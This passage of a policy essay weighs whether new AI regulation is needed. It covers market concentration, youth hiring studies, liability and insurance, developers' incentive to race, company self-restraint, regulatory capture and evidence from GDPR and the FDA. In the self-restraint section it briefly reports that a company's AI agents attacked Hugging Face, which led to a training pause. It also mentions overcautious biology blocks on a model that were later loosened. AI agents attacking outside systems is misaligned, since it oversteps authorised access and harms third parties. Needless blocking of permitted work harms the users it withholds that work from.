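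The AI market showed little sign of monopoly when Korinek and Vipra wrote. Developers were pricing access close to cost, and one new entrant had reached the top within 17 months, according to the summary *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*. Models that anyone can download also limit what the leading companies can charge. If competition weakens, governments can already use antitrust law to block mergers and challenge exclusive deals. Antitrust law only indirectly addresses Korinek and Vipra's more serious concern, that control of very advanced AI could bring unprecedented power. This concern connects market concentration to the risk of coups.

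Financial instability also falls mostly under existing powers. INSEE (2026), France's statistics office, thinks a sharp correction in the AI boom would have a major impact on US economic activity. It adds that the International Monetary Fund considers the risk of a bubble lower than in the dot-com years, based on share prices relative to earnings. Investors' losses of their own money are not a market failure, but losses on borrowed money can bring down lenders and cut off credit to businesses that have nothing to do with AI. Debt is a large part of why the 2008 crash did so much more harm than the 2000 crash. Bank regulators can limit risky lending without judging what AI models can do.

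### What has happened to jobs so far

The US economy as a whole shows little damage. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, though hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. Companies may blame AI to distract from poor sales, or keep quiet about it to avoid bad publicity. The count also leaves out people whom companies didn't hire because of AI.

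In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found a shortfall in hiring, using records from the payroll company ADP that covered between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at the same set of firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6 percent overall and by 4 percent in the most exposed group.

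Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, 19 percent fewer than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had kept pace with the rest. This gap, the study's headline figure, was 15 percent a year earlier. Older workers had no comparable gap. Employers were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, not dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with their own work.

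French researchers found something similar. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France, combined government records of hiring with a survey of firms' AI use. The table shows changes for people aged 21 to 29 in permanent jobs since November 2022, as Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports them:

| | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
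|---|---|---|
| New hires | −28% | −7.5% |
| Contracts ending | −23% | −6% |

Employers were hiring about 75,000 fewer young people a year into the exposed occupations. But fewer people were also leaving, so firms had fewer posts to fill. This helps explain why Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. In such a market, newcomers struggle to find work even though people who already have jobs are fairly safe.

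By contrast, Statistics Canada found little evidence in November 2026 that AI was to blame for the fall in Canadian youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. An earlier study for the agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), found that employment generally grew whether or not AI could do much of the work. Hiring had slowed both in jobs exposed to AI and in jobs that weren't, and almost 90 percent of firms that adopted AI reported no change in staff numbers, according to Signal49's *AI on the Horizon*.

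### Why the studies disagree

The studies' results differ partly because they measure different things. The American study tracks how many people have jobs, the French one mainly tracks hires and departures, and the age groups differ. The researchers also estimated exposure to AI differently, so the same occupation can rank high on one scale and lower on the other. The Americans' main measure came from GPT-4's ratings of tasks, while the French had a language model score tasks with allowances for expertise, physical presence and human contact.

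Timing is a more serious challenge to the idea that AI caused the decline. Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that US vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply during the rest of that year. When vacancies began to fall, the Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates, but ChatGPT had not yet been released. Firms that stop hiring shrink slowly as people leave, so employment could have started falling in late 2022 even without AI.

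Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The figures below compare the change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations with that in the least exposed fifth:

| Adjusted for | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 |
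| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept widening long after rates had peaked. Remote work explains only a little, though it may make employers less keen on young people, according to research covered by Dobson (2026) in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* Adjusting for education halves the gap, and what remains after all three adjustments is small enough that it could be due to chance. Young graduates might be struggling for a reason unrelated to AI. But AI is good at the written, codified knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's real effect. The researchers found a similar divergence in jobs that don't need a degree, which suggests that education doesn't fully explain the gap.

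The payroll data also come disproportionately from large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not causal. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, but the size of the effect is still very uncertain. In Canada, youth hiring was weak across occupations, and anyone who looked only at exposed jobs might have blamed AI.

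### Sharing the gains as a separate reason to act

Everything so far concerns waste, but the translator who moved from $100 to $60 might also have a claim to help, even though the market worked perfectly. She did nothing wrong, yet she bears the whole cost of a change that benefits her clients. A government can justify helping her, even without a market failure, if it judges that the winners should share some of their gains.

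People often confuse the efficiency argument with the fairness argument and so choose the wrong remedy. A tax that corrects inefficient automation should match the size of the distortion, and in Beraja and Zorzi's model it phases out as workers find new occupations. Someone concerned about fairness has no reason to stop there if the gains still go mostly to shareholders, and might accept some inefficiency in exchange for a more equal result. Beraja and Zorzi note that earlier economists had justified taxing automation on those grounds.

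The fairness argument doesn't obviously support a programme specifically for workers who lose their jobs to AI. A cashier who loses her job because the shop went bankrupt is in the same position as one replaced by a machine. Telling the two apart would also be difficult, since economists struggle to do it even with millions of payroll records. A general safety net avoids this problem by covering both. The best reason for a programme specific to AI is that AI might displace so many people at once that ordinary programmes can't cope.

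### Measurement, wage insurance and income support

Amodei thinks AI may displace workers faster and more lastingly than earlier technologies did. He proposes better official statistics, wage insurance, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and training grants. If job losses prove large and permanent, he also proposes long-term income support, such as a universal basic income. He accepts that these measures would be somewhat inefficient, but thinks growth from AI would probably make up for it.

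Better statistics are worth funding now. Existing US surveys either don't collect the necessary details or have too few respondents to track young workers in particular occupations, so the best evidence comes from data on one company's customers. Governments could use the tax and employment records they already hold for nearly everyone.

Wage insurance pays people part of the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job. If someone earning $60,000 could find only a $40,000 job, a scheme that covered half the gap would pay her $10,000 a year for a limited time. It encourages people to go back to work quickly, whereas unemployment benefits stop when they do. It also directly reduces the borrowing problem. But it helps people who have lost a job, and the evidence so far suggests that the people affected are young people who never got one. Incentives to avoid layoffs could make things worse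 for them by reducing turnover further. A temporary subsidy for hiring and training beginners would fit the evidence better, though some of the money would go to firms that would have hired them anyway.

Opponents think the existing system is good enough. Unemployment insurance supports people between jobs, income taxes already take a share of AI profits and high salaries, and earlier waves of technology ended with most people in work at higher real wages. In *Taxing Robots Won't Help Workers or Create Jobs*, Smith criticizes using taxes to slow automation. Postponing a 1 percent gain in US output by a year would cost roughly $300 billion. Paying $20,000 to each of a million displaced workers would cost $20 billion, most of which would be transferred between people rather than lost to the economy. On these numbers, compensation is cheaper than delay unless AI displaces more than 15 million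 people.

This is a good economic argument against broad taxes on AI, but none of these calculations includes the risk of a catastrophe. It is a weaker argument against helping workers, because the comparison favours compensation only if somebody pays it. US unemployment insurance, for example, generally doesn't cover graduates who can't find a first job, because it requires a work history.

The existing system would also struggle if Amodei is right about lasting displacement. Unemployment benefits and wage insurance help people get by until their earnings recover, as does slower automation in Beraja and Zorzi's model. If earnings never recovered, people would have no later income to borrow against, and the case for support would rest almost entirely on fairness. With US unemployment at 4 percent, the possibility of lasting displacement doesn't justify starting a basic income now. Congress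 could instead pass a law that automatically extends benefits if long-term unemployment rises past a set level, which would cost very little if the jobs never disappeared.

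## Would liability law, insurance and company self-restraint be enough?

New measures add little where existing law and private arrangements already control a risk. Courts can make companies pay for the harm they cause, insurers can charge careless companies more, and companies can restrain themselves.

### The case for existing law

The International Center for Law and Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* argues that most supposedly new AI harms are old legal problems. Laws on fraud, negligence and discrimination already apply, product liability law covers injuries from faulty products, and consumer protection law covers false claims about what an AI can do. Courts have refined these rules over decades and apply them only after someone is harmed, so the rules don't delay harmless products.

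Officials already apply existing rules to AI. The Cato Institute points to a notice from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers, reminding them that its ordinary rules apply when they use AI. Judges have punished lawyers for filing briefs with material that an AI made up. Miller (2026), in *US federal, state officials fighting AI cyber threats with existing laws*, reports that state attorneys general are applying privacy and consumer protection laws to AI incidents and that the Trump administration has used export controls to pressure AI companies.

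The threat of a lawsuit can also change what a company does before anyone gets hurt. Kessler (2026), in *The Real AI Fear*, gives the example of BMW and Mercedes, which both had German approval for cars that let drivers take their eyes off the road but paused the rollout in 2026. If such a car crashes, a court will probably blame the carmaker, whereas it would blame the driver of a less automated car. The companies cited cost, so the role of liability is Kessler's guess, though a plausible one. AI developers also worry about their reputations, since a customer such as a bank can switch to another developer's model fairly easily.

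Even supporters of this argument accept a limit to it. ICLE objects mainly to the patchwork of state AI laws, and it would leave truly novel problems on the scale of existential risk for Congress to consider.

### When lawsuits work better than rules

The economist Steven Shavell gave the standard account of this choice in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability encourages care by making harm expensive, while regulation requires particular precautions in advance. Shavell compared them on four points:

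1. If companies know more than officials about a risk and how to reduce it, liability works better, because it lets them choose the precautions.
2. If a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, it has too little reason to prevent it, so regulation works better.
3. If a company can often escape being sued, for example because victims can't tell who harmed them, regulation again works better.
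4. Courts spend money only when somebody sues, while a regulator has to check everyone, so liability is usually cheaper to run.

For biological attacks, most of these points favour regulation. Developers know their models best, but governments know more about pathogens and the people who might use them. The attacker may be dead, in hiding or penniless. The developer is easier to find, but a victim's family would have to show that the developer's model enabled the attack, rather than a textbook or a competitor's model. No company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Regulation also costs less than usual, because only a handful of companies build frontier models.

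Liability works better against ordinary cyberattacks. A software maker knows its own code better than any official does, and it can usually pay for a single break-in. Hackers are often abroad, though, and a dental practice that lost $5,000 won't hire a lawyer to recover it. Class actions help when one flaw harms thousands of customers. But a long blackout, like a pandemic, could cost more than the responsible company is worth.

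Political harm is hard to value in money. Existing rules worked against the fake Biden call in New Hampshire because investigators could trace the man behind it. But a court that rules three years after an election can't rerun it, and a foreign intelligence service won't appear in court. Anyone who seized power with AI would probably control the courts too.

Shavell's comparison hardly applies to lost jobs, because an employer who replaces a translator with software hasn't legally wronged her. Making companies pay damages for every job they automate would effectively be a tax on automation.

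Lawsuits are also slow. At a 2023 Senate hearing, Senator Josh Hawley asked whether it would be enough to let people sue AI companies. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, answered that litigation can take a decade or more, and Hawley replied that the threat of it is still powerful. Marcus (2026) revisits this exchange in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* because some technology investors now present liability as a reason not to regulate. He points out that aviation has both liability and regulation, and Hawley now supports both for AI. The threat of a lawsuit is still powerful for many harms, but only if the company expects to be able to pay.

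### When the harm is bigger than the company

Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion, and its next model has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is 1 percent of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only 1 percent of $100 billion, or $1 billion. It therefore has a financial reason to prevent just 1 percent of the expected harm. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof" because a court could order it to pay the full amount but couldn't collect it.

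Here is how that company would see two precautions that cost $2 billion each:

| Precaution | Expected harm prevented | Company's expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the chance of the disaster | $50 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Limit the disaster to $1 trillion | $90 billion | $0 |

A company that considered only its own money would refuse both precautions. The second is better for society but worth nothing to the company, which would go bankrupt either way.

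Being richer helps only a little. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Even a company worth $1 trillion would have a financial reason to prevent only a tenth of the harm in this example. Managers may care about more than money, especially if the disaster could kill them too. The problem also disappears for smaller accidents, because the $100 billion company could pay in full for $10 billion in harm.

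One popular reform is strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues this would shift risk from society to the companies seeking the revenue. Victims would no longer have to prove that a developer was careless, which is difficult when nobody agrees on what careful AI development looks like. But strict liability can't make a company pay more than it owns. Amodei prefers liability based on fault and thinks liability alone can't ensure safety (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026).

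### Making companies pay for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Since nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe, he argued that courts should award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. A company would pay these on top of compensating its victims.

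Suppose releasing a model carries a 10 percent chance of an accident costing $100 million and a 0.1 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The catastrophe's expected cost is $1 billion. Under Weil's proposal, if the smaller accident happens, the court adds punitive damages to cover the catastrophe risk. Because that accident has a one in ten chance of happening, the court sets those damages at $10 billion. The developer then expects to pay 0.1 × ($0.1 billion + $10 billion) = $1.01 billion, which equals the total expected harm. Weil would also make developers strictly liable and require them to carry insurance so that there is money to collect.

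This works only if smaller accidents tend to come first and have similar causes. An engineered pandemic might come without warning. Jurors would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen, which is at least as hard for them as for a regulator. Punitive damages also couldn't fix the incentives of the $100 billion company in the earlier example. Its expected harm equals its entire value, so for damages to match that harm, it would have to expect to lose everything even if no catastrophe happened.

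American law is another obstacle to Weil's approach. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is 100 times the compensation. However, the Court has let judges consider harm that could have happened, so the approach isn't hopeless, but it would probably need new legislation.

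### Insurers as regulators

Insurance can make people less careful, because the insurer pays for their mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers try to limit it by inspecting customers, charging careful ones less, making them pay part of each loss and refusing to cover the worst. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm overall only when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

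Suppose a developer worth $5 billion has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a $20 billion accident. Better containment would halve that chance and cost $150 million a year. Without insurance, the developer can lose no more than its $5 billion, so containment saves it only 0.01 × $5 billion = $50 million a year, and it doesn't pay for it. Now suppose the law requires it to insure against the full $20 billion. A premium that just covers the expected loss would be $400 million a year, or $200 million with better containment, so the developer pays for the containment. But if the insurer can't tell good containment from bad, the premium stays at $400 million. Better containment then saves the developer nothing, so it has even less reason to improve than it would without insurance.

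Trout thinks insurance could help most with catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, since customers already punish companies for faulty products. But developers are unlikely to buy such cover voluntarily, because insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks and a developer that couldn't pay for a disaster has little reason to insure against one.

Trout therefore recommends a legal requirement to insure against catastrophes, but not against more routine harms. The requirement would encourage a single specialised insurer, because competing insurers have sometimes set premiums too low to win business, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. A monopoly has less reason to do that, though it might become complacent. Ideally, the insurer would be a mutual, which its customers own. Developers who had to help pay for each other's disasters would have reason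 to monitor one another. The requirement would also ban "pure captives", which are insurers owned by the company they cover. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the research.

Insurance has the same problem as liability when the harm is large enough, because the insurer can run out of money too. US law requires nuclear operators to carry insurance, and their policies and a shared industry fund provide about $16 billion per accident. If the $100 billion developer had three times that much cover, or $48 billion, the developer and its insurer together would still have reason to prevent only about 1.5 percent of the expected harm.

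Insurers also depend on government. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman point out that insurers can't price AI risk until the law is clear about who is liable. Hadfield and Freedman want governments to license private organisations to check AI systems. Under a bill introduced in Ohio, courts would presume that a developer that had passed such checks took reasonable care, unless the person suing could show otherwise.

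As Hadfield and Freedman say, liability rules are themselves an exercise of public authority. A court or legislature would have to impose strict liability, allow larger punitive damages or require insurance, so people who want stronger liability for AI instead of regulation are choosing one kind of state action over another.

### Why developers race

Competition makes the incentives worse, because a developer that slows down may lose its lead. Gan (2026) models this problem in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, covering the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all developers. If there is no catastrophe, one developer wins a commercial prize, and finishing earlier improves a developer's chances of winning.

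Here is an example with two developers, using Gan's figures for the value of a lead and of earlier payment, but with invented dollar amounts and an invented level of danger. Each developer has a business worth $100 billion, and one of them will also win a prize worth $300 billion. They are level, so each has a stake of $100 billion + 0.5 × $300 billion = $250 billion. One of them considers finishing a month earlier:

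1. Its chance of winning the prize rises from 50 to about 51.9 percent, which is worth $5.6 billion.
2. Getting its money a month sooner is worth 0.25 percent of its stake, or $0.6 billion.
3. Hurrying adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, which costs it 0.02 × $250 billion = $5 billion.

It comes out $1.2 billion ahead. The other developer loses $5.6 billion from its worse chance of winning and $5 billion from the extra danger. But the other developer can hurry too. The table shows what one developer gains or loses in each case:

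| | The other keeps its pace | The other hurries |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps its pace | $0 | −$10.6 billion |
| It hurries | +$1.2 billion | −$9.4 billion |

Each of the two developers is $1.2 billion better off if it hurries, whatever the other does. But if both hurry, neither gets ahead, and each is $9.4 billion worse off than if both had kept their pace. This is a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) noted. The figures don't include the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

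Gan's general result is a "hurdle", meaning how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept it. With N developers, the hurdle is

N · r + κ · (N − 1) · π

where r is the monthly discount rate (0.25 percent), κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term contains N because each developer counts only its own share of the danger it adds. With two developers, κ = 7.5 percent and π = 0.6, the hurdle is 2 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 0.6 = 5 percent a month. If one rule bound both developers, neither could get ahead, so they would together accept a delay that reduced the danger by just 0.25 percent. In the example, a month's delay by both reduces it by about 4 percentage points. They would therefore welcome a rule requiring that delay, but neither would accept it alone.

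With three developers the hurdle rises to 8.3 percent, and Gan's main calculation gives these results:

| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 18 months | 75% |
| One developer slows almost to a stop | not given | 57% |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

The 75 percent is an assumption Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also chose κ to make the developers race at an assumed speed. If the risk starts at 25 percent instead, a common rule with no limit on delay lowers it to 3.8 percent. If it starts below about 12 percent, competition for the prize can no longer account for the assumed speed in the model. The result also depends on safety researchers learning enough from the extra time. If they learned nothing,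 delay would only lengthen the period of danger. The model leaves out foreign competitors too, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the incentive to race requires only two fairly plausible assumptions, that developers benefit from leading and that a catastrophe would hurt everyone.

Liability can't remove that incentive. In the model, every developer already loses everything it has in a catastrophe, so a court could take nothing more. Extra safety work helps less than one might expect. When Gan raised the share of computing power that every developer devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the developers raced faster and the risk fell only to 53.6 percent. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so it doesn't slow the race in the model either.

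Openness does slow the race. In the model, if every developer published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. But real developers keep some research private or publish it late, and full publication would also help foreign competitors.

### What companies have done on their own

In the model, a limit that one developer adopts alone achieves about 27 percent of what it would achieve if it applied to everyone. That benefit is well worth having if companies actually restrain themselves.

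AI companies' written safety policies have become weaker under competition. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause alone, reasoning that pausing wouldn't help if competitors carried on. OpenAI revised its policy in April 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar safeguards. Both companies may be right that stopping alone would achieve little, but customers and governments can't rely much on a promise that a company may withdraw when keeping it hurts its business.

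Companies have still shown some restraint, even when it was costly. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale, and OpenAI paused training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, as Kahn (2026) notes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns like these were a good first step, but the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify.

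The clearest recent case of self-restraint came on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted more time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Anthropic's shares had started trading only 11 days earlier, which made it a difficult time to tell investors about a delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

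The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, according to *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, and the company can use what it learns once training begins.

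This estimate measures only speed, whereas Anthropic's stated aim was better security and alignment. Six weeks of work on those could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise. But Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and the estimated delay is only a few days.

Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that continuing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Waiting has a limited effect because researchers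 can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they are not independent.

Amodei defends self-restraint mainly by arguing that it spreads to other companies. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens but objects that Anthropic, by competing at the frontier, also pushes other companies to go faster.

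Developers could instead agree to slow down together. Each would still gain by secretly speeding up, so somebody would have to check that they all complied. The agreement could also break antitrust law. Only the government could grant an exemption, and Hawley has already attacked AI executives for wanting one.

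## Could government action do more harm than the risks it targets?

Developers who want to slow down together need the government's help, and so do victims whose losses are larger than any company could pay. But the government might do the job badly. In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), the economist Harold Demsetz accused his colleagues of a "nirvana" approach, in which they found a flaw in a real market, imagined a government without flaws, and recommended handing the problem to it. Demsetz wanted them to compare the market with whatever would actually replace it.

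Suppose a risk costs the public $100 million a year. An ideal rule would remove the whole risk and cost $30 million to follow, for a gain of $70 million. After lobbying and compromise, the legislature passes a rule that removes 40 percent of the risk and costs $50 million. The public is $10 million worse off than with no rule, even though the market failure was real.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Dickinson (2026) argues that general law, such as negligence, fraud and contract law, usually handles new technology better than statutes written for it. A fair comparison of the two also has to include the failings of courts, which can take a decade to decide a case and can't make a company pay more than it owns.

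### What officials can't know

Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that central planners fail because the knowledge they need is scattered among millions of people. Dickinson points out that to regulate self-driving cars perfectly, officials would have to know how the sensors work, how bad the roads are in each town, and how much risk each person would accept for a more convenient trip. Nobody can collect all of this, partly because people don't know their own preferences until they have to choose. Dickinson also doubts that legislators can write wise rules for generative AI, since researchers have studied moderate drinking for a century and still disagree about whether it is bad for us.

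His main case study is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Congress aimed it at skilled hackers who broke into sensitive government and financial systems, but it also punished anyone who "exceeds authorized access" to a computer. Congress later extended it to practically every machine connected to the internet. Once office computers were common, an employee who checked her personal email against company policy had arguably committed a federal crime. Employers used the statute in workplace disputes, and prosecutors could choose whom to charge from a huge number of people who had technically broken it. The Supreme Court did not narrow it until 2021, ruling six to three in the case of a police officer who had searched a licence plate database for private reasons.

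This is good evidence that a vaguely worded law about an unfamiliar technology can be applied far beyond its purpose. But the same statute is the main federal law against hacking, so it is one of the existing laws that opponents of new AI rules rely on. Prosecutors would have struggled without it. A narrower statute would have been better than either the one Congress passed or none, and the courts took 35 years to narrow the one it passed.

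Hayek's argument is also stronger against some AI rules than others. It is strong against privacy rules, because knowledge of how much privacy people would give up for a better app is scattered among the users themselves. It is weaker against rules meant to stop models from helping novices make viruses, because a few developers, biologists and security agencies hold most of the relevant knowledge. These experts may still be wrong, as the forecasters were about the Active Site laboratory trial, but they can test their views by running another trial.

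Dickinson prefers flexible standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, to precise rules, such as a speed limit. Standards are less predictable but go out of date more slowly. But legislatures can write standards too. A statute could require developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic misuse and leave the details for later, which would avoid some of the problems he describes.

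### Rules that favour large companies

The economist George Stigler wrote in 1971 that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture. Suppose a rule keeps out new competitors and lets two AI companies charge 100 million customers an extra $2 a year each. The companies gain $200 million a year and will hire lobbyists to defend the rule, while customers are unlikely to fight it over $2. Capture is easier in technical subjects because officials have to ask the industry how its products work.

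Dickinson uses California's 2018 consumer privacy law as his example. A property developer had paid for a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators hurried to pass their own statute before voters could approve his. Lobbyists supplied some of the language and softened the requirements. Large companies could afford the compliance costs more easily than small ones. Dickinson concludes that the choice is between the status quo and whatever Google might want the law to be. That goes further than his own evidence, because he accepts that the statute meaningfully expanded people's rights and encouraged other places to consider similar laws.

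The same suspicion applies to AI companies that ask for regulation. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, made sure the June 2026 executive order on testing models was voluntary and avoided licences because he feared the biggest developers would capture a licensing system. The fear is reasonable. If compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be 0.025 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion and 25 percent for one with sales of $20 million.

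A revenue threshold largely prevents regulation from keeping start-ups out of the market. The strictest duties in California's SB 53, for example, apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a small company exempt from those duties could still release a dangerous model. The threshold also doesn't prevent the opposite kind of capture, in which companies lobby for weak rules or none. The White House's proposal to protect developers from responsibility for other people's misuse of their models would be worth a lot to the largest companies, and Stigler's theory that industries seek regulation for their own benefit suggests they would lobby for that too.

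### What Europe's privacy law did to apps and investment

The best measurements of how a broad technology law affects innovation come from studies of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It gives people rights over their personal data and allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide sales.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. After GDPR took effect, about a third of the available apps disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. In the paper's model, the long-run benefit that users get from apps falls by about a third. The loss is so large because developers can't tell in advance which apps will be popular, so half as many attempts means fewer surprise successes.

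Investment also seems to have fallen. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared young technology companies in the EU with American ones. In the months after the law took effect, the EU companies made 17.6 percent fewer deals with investors, and the average deal raised 39.6 percent less. Investors may have moved some of that money to other countries or held it until the rules became clearer, so the worldwide loss was probably smaller than these figures suggest.

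*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers for their EU visitors one week after the GDPR took effect. Websites mostly kept the biggest suppliers, such as Google, and concentration in the supplier market rose by 17 percent. Both changes had faded overall by the end of the year, but they lasted in advertising. So a rule can help large companies even when they opposed it.

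These studies show that the GDPR's costs were large, but none of them puts a value on the extra privacy, so they can't show that it did more harm than good. The GDPR also covers almost every business that handles Europeans' data, including two-person game developers. The closest AI equivalent would be a law that covered every employer or shop using AI. A rule for the few companies that build frontier models would affect small businesses only indirectly, if models became more expensive or arrived later.

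### Delays that nobody notices

Dickinson thinks the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is too cautious because people blame it more for approving harmful drugs than for delaying good ones. The victims of a harmful drug can be identified, but nobody can tell which patients died because a good drug was delayed.

A 1992 law sped up drug approvals by letting the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Drugs that were approved in that period and later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most about 56,000. These estimates support the complaint that regulatory delay does harm. They also suggest that the remedy may be a better-staffed regulator, since the FDA kept its power to refuse drugs. That power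 had protected most Americans from thalidomide, which caused thousands of serious birth defects elsewhere around 1960.

Nuclear power is a similar case. Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power causes 0.03, including deaths from the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents. After Fukushima, Germany shut down more than half of its nuclear capacity and replaced much of it with coal power and imports. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from deaths caused by dirtier air.

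Old rules can also block new designs when they are slow to change, a problem legal scholars call "ossification". American nuclear rules developed around large reactors cooled by ordinary water, and in 2019 Congress gave the regulator until the end of 2027 to write rules suitable for other types. An AI rule that took eight years to revise would outlast many generations of models. An expiry date would help, because legislators would have to renew the rule or let it lapse.

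Whether testing an AI model is worth the delay depends heavily on how long the testing takes. Suppose a new model would help doctors save 12,000 lives a year. If testing delays its release by a month, 1,000 people die whom it would have helped save. If the test cuts the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 1,000 lives on average, which equals the number lost to the delay. A year of testing would have to cut the chance by 1.2 percentage points to offset the lives lost.

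Companies can be overcautious too, as Anthropic was with its biology blocks on Claude Fable 5. But Anthropic loosened them within months of the model's release, and in the meantime its customers could switch to a competitor, an option people don't have when they disagree with a regulator.

### Safety powers as political weapons

An agency can't pursue every violation, so someone has to choose which ones to pursue, and that person may use the choice against political enemies. Dickinson cites the IRS's scrutiny of conservative Tea Party groups under President Obama and investigations of elite universities under President Trump. Both examples are disputed, and later reporting found that the IRS had also scrutinized groups on the left.

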